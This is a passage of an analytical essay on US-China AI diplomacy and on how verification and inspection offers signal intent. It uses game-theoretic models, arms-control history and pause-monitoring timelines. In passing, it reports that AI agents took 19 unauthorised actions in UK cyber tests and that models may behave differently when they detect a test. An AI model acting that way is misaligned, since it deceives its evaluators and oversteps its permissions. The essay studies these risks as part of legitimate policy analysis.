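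Inspectors would also have little to check yet, because the two countries have not agreed on any training and testing steps. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would give inspectors some procedures to check. The governments had set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

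### Warm words and chip curbs in Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres in other countries. Exporters would need a licence to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved had its headquarters in the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule took effect on the day of the meeting and that China threatened countermeasures.

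The curbs are a costly signal, since American firms may lose sales and China may retaliate. But they don't show whether the United States is peaceful, because a peaceful state that feared Chinese AI might impose them, and so might a state that wanted to keep China weak until it could dominate the country. CSET's warning about contradictory signals applies here, because Chinese officials had to interpret the curbs alongside Washington's offer to cooperate on safety.

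Sometimes both signals came from the same person. Bessent had proposed the incident channel, but his department also helped draft the curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. He had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict chip exports. Guo Shan, an economist interviewed by CNA, thinks this infighting leaves the Chinese unsure whom they can talk to. If officials in one department can undo what another has promised, a rival should be careful about treating either the promise or its reversal as evidence of what the United States as a whole wants.

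Xi's hospitality was no more revealing. He met Trump at the airport, which CNA says he had not done for any other leader since taking office. But he wanted Trump to restrain the officials who were pressing for tougher chip controls, so he had reason to be friendly whatever his aims.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, and said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. It said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"). Xi and President Biden made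 a narrower promise in 2024, to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans, according to the same article.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider who saw a drone strike could hardly tell whether an officer had considered the target or had just approved whatever the software suggested. Either government could break the promise to keep humans in charge without the other noticing, so the promise is cheap talk, even if both presidents meant it.

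Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things." Even if Xi believed him, the reassurance would last only as long as the two men stayed in power. Trump had two years left in office, and his party had just lost control of both chambers of Congress.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that officers from the two countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters. Colby's statement is a clear case of cheap talk. The military meetings may prevent a collision at sea, which neither a peaceful nor an aggressive state wants.

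### Dong Ting on proof before trust

Many proposals assume that the two countries have to rebuild trust before they can cooperate on AI safety. Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks this is the wrong order. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) points to Cold War arms control, in which each side used satellites, seismic instruments and inspections so that it wouldn't have to rely on the other's goodwill.

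Dong also explains why American safety practices don't reassure China. American institutions largely write the standards, American companies build the models, and outsiders can't easily tell who assessed the models. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected institutions in April, it presented the decision as responsible. Dong thinks access to such models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, and that the language of AI safety has also served to protect American firms and justify export controls. A safety measure that keeps Chinese users out looks to an observer in Beijing much like an attempt to hold China back.

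Dong also acknowledges that Washington has little reason to be reassured by an "open safety pledge without external verification", however sincere the pledge may be.

As a remedy, Dong proposes tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that don't reveal its weights. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would design them together. Dong accepts that politics would still affect where the countries draw red lines, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. The checks would therefore have to be continuous and designed on the assumption that states will try to evade them.

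History partly supports Dong. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted inspections while they distrusted each other, but Argentina and Brazil set up joint inspections only after they trusted each other. Dong's proposal would also work better as a substitute for trust than as a way to create it, because a hostile government would have little to fear from a cryptographic proof. Dong could reply that Washington would then need to know less about what Beijing wants, but that is true only of the declared model, not of systems Beijing might build elsewhere.

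And Dong is an academic making a proposal. Observers can't treat it as an offer from the Chinese government.

### Letting allies test the models

The foreign officials who already test American AI models come from friendly countries. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, having both examined the model before its release. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 model the following month. The British institute has continued to test American systems, and in August 2026, as Dong recounts, it reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests.

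The companies gave British testers enough access to find something embarrassing, so the offer was more than a gesture. But it reveals hardly anything about American intentions towards China. Britain is a close ally that already shares intelligence with the United States, so Washington has little to fear from what British testers learn. Even if the United States were planning to dominate China, it would want a competent ally to find the faults in American models.

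Joint testing could be more useful as practice, because staff at the institutes learn how to test someone else's model and how to agree on what the results mean. An American and a Chinese team would need the same skills, but Lee and Hedlin say China does not yet have a central testing body like the one in the US Commerce Department.

### Promises by American companies

In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what they called super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Lee and Hedlin note that it doesn't require companies to report problems to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. They expect the companies to do most of the safety testing themselves.

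A careless company could sign the accord almost as easily as a careful one, because breaking it carries no legal penalty. A breach might bring bad publicity, but only if someone outside the company learned of it. The promise of an external auditor could become more informative once auditors are working and the public knows what they can see.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

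Evaluators who work in a company's office for months will hear about cancelled tests, unexplained training runs and arguments over release dates. A company that regularly ignored its own safety rules would have more to fear from these evaluators than one that followed its rules, so this offer comes closest to meeting the separating condition. How close depends partly on whether the evaluators can choose what to look at, talk to staff in private and publish without permission. If the company expelled them, the public would probably notice.

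Anthropic's pledge is also better evidence than OpenAI's, because Anthropic committed before its main rival did, whereas OpenAI would have attracted suspicion by not following. Both companies will deserve more credit once the evaluators have been at work for a while.

### What a company's consent reveals about its government

Even a very open company reveals little about its government's intentions. CSET's brief describes how Anthropic held back its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one, and counts the delay as an installment cost. The decision was some evidence about Anthropic, because a company determined to win the race would have been less willing to wait. But American officials did not make that decision, so an observer in Beijing could learn almost nothing from it about what they wanted.

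A company's consent to host evaluators is evidence about its government only if the government could have prevented it and a hostile government would have been more likely to do so than a cooperative one. Suppose companies are equally likely to volunteer under either kind of government, and a cooperative government would never stop them. If a hostile government would stop one volunteer in ten, a company's consent should raise a rival's belief that the government is cooperative from 0.5 to only 0.53. If it would stop eight in ten, the belief should rise to 0.83.

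The American case is probably nearer to the lower figure. A hostile administration could leave Anthropic's evaluators alone and do its secret work at a military site. If the evaluators are Americans, it would have even less reason to object. The Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, so if a Chinese laboratory admitted foreign evaluators, that would reveal more about Beijing's attitude. But Beijing might have ordered the laboratory to cooperate only for appearances.

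The government's own choices matter more. If Washington invited Chinese experts to join the evaluators at Anthropic, it would accept an easily avoidable risk to American secrets. Researchers have proposed reciprocal audits of this kind, but neither government appears to have offered one.

### Access that the law requires

A company that accepts outside checks because the law requires them reveals less about its intentions than one that volunteers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

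Careful and careless companies will both usually comply when faced with such a fine, so the Commission can't infer much from their cooperation. It may learn something if a company withdraws a model from Europe to avoid an evaluation, but the company may have decided that the European market isn't worth the paperwork.

Compulsory checks can produce more informative findings than voluntary ones, because they also cover companies that would not have volunteered. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should therefore prefer them. But a rival trying to learn about intentions should prefer an offer that the other side was free to withhold.

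An American company's compliance with the EU's law is no evidence of what the American government wants, because that government did not write the law. If Congress chose to pass a law requiring American laboratories to admit Chinese inspectors, Beijing could learn something from that choice, even though the laboratories would be compelled to comply.

The offers differ most in how much a hostile actor would have to fear from accepting them:

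| Offer | Who chose it | What it exposes | Extra risk for a hostile actor | If someone breaks their word | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | Almost nothing until someone uses it | None; it could pass off an attack as an accident | The other side may never know | Both fear accidents; nothing about wider aims |
| Exchange of testing practices | Both governments expected it | Methods, but no models or laboratories | None | Hard to detect | Some interest in safer models |
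| Human control of military AI | Both presidents, by Bessent's account | Nothing | None | Nobody can check | Almost nothing |
| Previewing new models | An idea that neither government had adopted | What a model can do | Very little | No agreement to break | Nothing yet |
| Joint testing by American and British institutes | Allied governments and the companies | Faults in particular models | Very little, because the testers are allies | Testers lose access and may say so | Almost nothing about American aims towards China |
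| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Internal controls, to an auditor | Little, until auditors have real access | No legal penalty | Very little about the companies or the government |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies | Possibly a great deal of internal work | Substantial for a careless company; little for a hostile government | Public embarrassment | Something about the companies; little about Washington |
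| Access under the EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | Models and source code, on request | Some, but refusal is expensive | Large fines | Little from compliance; more from what evaluators find |

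## How could checks be designed to reveal more about intent?

By December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had made the other an offer that would give a hostile government much to fear. A better-designed check would be risky for a hostile government but still safe enough for a peaceful one to accept. In the model of A and B, a hostile A refuses the check once the chance that inspectors will find its hidden project (*q*) exceeds 25%. That threshold depends on how much A gains from being believed (*G*, set at 16), how much it loses from leaked secrets (*L*, 6) and how much it loses if the project is found (*K*, 40).

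### Making a project harder to hide

B's inspectors learn little from a site that A picks. Suppose A has 20 large computing sites and hides its project at one of them. If the inspectors can pick any six, and would recognise the project on sight, *q* rises from almost nothing to 30%. A has to be willing to open all 20 sites, but it leaks secrets from only six. But a peaceful A may do legitimate military work at two of the sites, and the inspectors have a 52% chance of picking at least one of those. If B lets A exempt them, a hostile A can hide its project there.

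Short notice also raises *q*, because it leaves A less time to hide evidence. Soviet officials had months to clean up their biological laboratories before the visits of 1991. Short notice also forces a hostile A to keep its project concealed every day, whether or not inspectors come. If this constant concealment lowers A's payoff by another 5, a detection chance of 12.5% is enough to deter it. A peaceful A has nothing to conceal, so short notice causes it only some disruption.

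Private interviews raise *q* because a secret project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. Suppose 200 people know about A's project, and each has a 0.2% chance of telling an inspector about it in private. The chance that at least one talks is 33%. If a government official sits in on the interviews and the chance per person falls to 0.02%, the chance that at least one talks falls to 4%. These figures assume the inspectors can reach the people who know about the project. The staff of the declared laboratory may not know about it, so B should also ask to meet people who buy chips or connect power supplies. Interviews can also raise *L*, because an engineer who talks freely may explain a training method that B's laboratories would like to copy.

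Inspectors also need the right to follow up on anything odd. If they have a 40% chance of noticing an unexplained power cable, but A can avoid answering three questions in four, *q* is only 10%. Following up can also help a peaceful A by letting it clear up misunderstandings. In the basic model, a 10% chance of a false alarm cancels a peaceful A's gain of 4. If following up cuts that chance to 2%, A keeps 3.2 of the gain, minus whatever it loses by revealing secrets to explain itself.

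None of this helps if the project is at a site B doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track AI chips rather than search for secret data centres. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them, whereas a state could cheat without any single conspicuous site, since developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none left. They may have to cover fairly small sites, because even one with about 5,000 chips could contribute to a large covert run. Counting chips reveals how much computing power A has but little about how it trains its models, so it is one of the better ways to raise *q* without raising *L* by as much.

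B has some control over *K* and *G* too. It can raise *K* by agreeing with its allies in advance on what they will do if inspectors find a hidden project, so that A can't hope to talk them out of responding. It can also reward consent with things that a peaceful A values more than a hostile A would. Joint research that takes ten years to produce benefits is worth little to a government that plans to attack in three. Advanced chips would be a poor reward, because a hostile A could use them in its project.

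### Opening the whole laboratory

Many technical tools for checking AI agreements still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, a chip could report its location by measuring how quickly it exchanges messages with servers around the world. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the report, and existing chips may not be secure enough to prevent this. Inspectors could already visit the building where the chips are kept and count them instead.

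If B only wants to know where the chips are, it may need human inspectors just until the technology is ready. But inspectors may be better than the technology for judging A's intentions, because a person in the building can notice things that nobody programmed a chip to report.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this approach much further. It proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. They could also walk around data centres and question employees. The companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, and AI systems could help the inspectors search it. To look for projects outside these companies,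 the two governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each side had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

This would combine most of the features that raise *q*, but a peaceful government might refuse because it would also expose almost everything a company knows. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal most of these secrets, so inspectors would expose little more. This is a reasonable way to measure *L*, since A shouldn't count a secret as lost to inspectors if B would have had it anyway. But stealing takes time and sometimes fails, while inspectors would get everything at once. A company that improved its security would therefore have more to lose by letting them in. The argument also covers only trade secrets, and governments have refused inspections mostly to protect military secrets.

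The article's purpose is to enforce a slowdown, and it says the agreement would not need to rely on trust. If either country refused, the other could restrict its chip supplies or sabotage its training runs. Such threats may well get a reluctant government to agree, but, like any harsh punishment for refusal, they make its consent weaker evidence of its intent. B would have to rely more on what the inspectors found.

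### Building trust in small steps

A government that distrusts its rival won't begin by opening whole laboratories. The psychologist Charles Osgood worked on a similar problem during the nuclear arms race. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he observed that each Cold War move provoked a matching one from the other side. He thought conciliatory moves could be matched too. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* proposed that one side make a small conciliatory gesture and invite the other to respond. If the other side did, the next gesture could be riskier. He called this *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT.

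President Kennedy tried something like it in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He was familiar with Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous October, so they might have signed the treaty without his announcement.

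Osgood expected gestures to work because rivals tend to respond in kind. Kydd relies instead on the greater willingness of cooperative states to take risks, and his trial round can model one of Osgood's steps. With the payoffs used earlier, a cooperative state will make a gesture only if the gesture's weight is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), where *t* is the state's trust in the other side and a weight of 1 means the gesture risks as much as the main round. This limit rises quickly as trust grows.

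Suppose two states begin with a trust of only 0.05, and a hostile state is half as likely as a cooperative one to return each gesture. If we use Kydd's limit as a rough guide to every step, the states could progress as follows:

| Gestures returned so far | Trust | Largest gesture a cooperative state would risk next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
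| 4 | 0.46 | 10.7 |

At the start, neither state, however peaceful, would make a gesture with a weight of 0.5, but a cooperative state would make one after two smaller exchanges. A series of small risks can therefore build trust between states that would both refuse to take one large risk.

The weak point is the assumption that hostile states return only half as many gestures. If the gestures are small enough, a patient hostile state will return nearly all of them and wait for a bigger opportunity. If it returns 95%, three exchanges raise trust from 0.05 to only 0.06. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game had only one trial round, so it doesn't show whether people would be fooled this way.

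Each step therefore has to risk something a hostile state would rather keep. A could first let B's inspectors visit a site that A chooses, then let them choose from a list, then allow private interviews, and finally open its chip records for the whole country. B would learn almost nothing about A's intentions from the first visit, because *q* would be tiny. But A would learn whether B's inspectors misuse what they see. If they don't, a peaceful A has less reason to fear the next step.

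Osgood also wanted the gestures to be of different kinds, which would help B with Yoder's problem of states that cooperate on one issue and are hostile on another. B would learn more from a series of safety inspections if A also accepted limits on something it might use in an attack.

### Should B open its own laboratories in return?

A can accept inspectors unilaterally, or only if B accepts them too. Unilateral acceptance is usually better evidence of peaceful intent, because a reciprocal deal also lets A inspect B's laboratories, which a hostile A would value at least as much as a peaceful one.

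Suppose either type of A gains 3 from access to B's laboratories. With *L* at 6 and *q* at 0.30, a hostile A loses 2 by accepting inspectors unilaterally, so it refuses. In a reciprocal deal, the 3 from access turns that loss into a gain of 1, so it accepts. Since a peaceful A accepts in both cases, B can no longer tell the two types apart when the deal is reciprocal.

But reciprocity can also produce a signal when unilateral checks would not. If *L* is 12, a peaceful A loses 2 by accepting unilaterally, so neither type accepts. With reciprocal access, a peaceful A gains 1 and accepts, while a hostile A still loses 5 and refuses.

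| Leakage (*L*) | Kind of acceptance | Net result, cooperative / hostile | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Unilateral | 4 / −2 | Cooperative only |
| 6 | Reciprocal | 7 / 1 | Both |
| 12 | Unilateral | −2 / −8 | Neither |
| 12 | Reciprocal | 1 / −5 | Cooperative only |

The more a check exposes, the more likely A is to need something in return. Past treaties fit this pattern. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Three of the top four were treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by the 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons with 58.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. The scores depend partly on how much weight the researchers chose to give features such as deep access. The researchers attribute the strong bilateral treaties to both sides having equal incentive and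 ability to demand rigorous checks. They expect deep access to be harder to arrange and justify for AI.

A country's offer to open its laboratories if a rival does the same can be weak evidence of peaceful intent, because the country gives up nothing if the rival refuses. The rival can test the offer by accepting it. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections, then found that it couldn't accept them itself.

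For two peaceful states, though, a believable conditional offer may be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligent AI would be so dangerous that the United States and China would each rather hold back, provided the other does too. In that situation, one state can get the other to cooperate by credibly promising to cooperate if the other does. If either state would prefer to win the race, the promise isn't enough.

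### Paying a deposit

A could also back its promise with the deposit that Patell and Guest propose. A third party would hold the deposit in escrow, and A would lose it if A used AI to overwhelm a rival.

If A got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore look for an asset that A could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. They suggest that A keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If A broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy them. But A might worry that the host would steal any models A ran there.

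The right size for the deposit is also hard to decide. A deposit of 6 is enough to restrain a hostile A if overwhelming B is worth 6 to it, but if overwhelming B is worth 100, A would give up a deposit of 20 and still be 80 ahead. To keep the deposit from becoming trivial as AI makes A richer, Patell and Guest mention that it could grow with A's economy or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the holder and B at the same moment, before the holder could destroy the deposit.

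Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's calculations when its survival is at stake. They prefer verification, which lets each side see whether the other is cheating but doesn't change either side's incentives.

B wouldn't learn much about A's intentions even from a large enough deposit. As with tied hands, a peaceful A and a hostile A would both pay it and keep their word, unless the hostile A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

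A deposit could reveal more if A also forfeited it when inspectors found a hidden project, because this would raise *K*. With *q* at 15%, inspections alone don't deter a hostile A, but adding a deposit of 27 would. With *q* at 5%, the deposit would have to be 160. If the hostile A expects to gain 110 from B's trust instead of 16, even a *q* of 15% would require a deposit of more than 650. Deposits therefore work best when inspectors are good and a hostile A expects only a modest gain from B's trust. A false alarm would also cost a peaceful A its deposit, so it would want to know who decides whether it has cheated.

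### Why consent has to be renewed

Inspections that protect B now may no longer protect it in two years, even if B has judged A's intentions correctly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of more capable AI. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both stop improving their models but keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months.

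If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits two years, it has much more computing power and needs only 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half the time to notice and respond.

Monitoring then has to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes its own work. At the start, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. As the window shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to maintain that chance, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

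| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for enough monitoring (racing gives 1.0) | Chance of timely discovery if monitoring never increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 32% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 17% |

In this example, cooperation can last only through month 18.9. That date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only to month 10.9. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and so worth more. Cooperation is harder between near equals, because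 a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the outset, which is too little time for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

In Gan's model, each government knows what the other wants, and only their actions are secret. The model therefore can't be used to work out what A's acceptance of checks reveals about its intent. It is relevant to how long B can safely act on its trust before B needs more protection.

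It does suggest why consent to the same inspections could become less informative over time. If we use the chances in the last column as *q* in the model of A and B, a hostile A would refuse at the start, when *q* is 32%, but accept after a year, when *q* is 24%, because it would be more likely to finish before the inspectors found anything. B would then need more frequent visits or wider access to learn as much from A's consent as before.

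The agreement between A and B could set a date each year on which A has to accept stronger checks or leave. Each decision would give B fresh evidence about whoever governs A at the time. However, a hostile A could use a renewal date to leave lawfully just as it becomes strong. To limit that risk, the agreement could let inspections continue for some months after a refusal, for at least as long as B would need to restart its own work.
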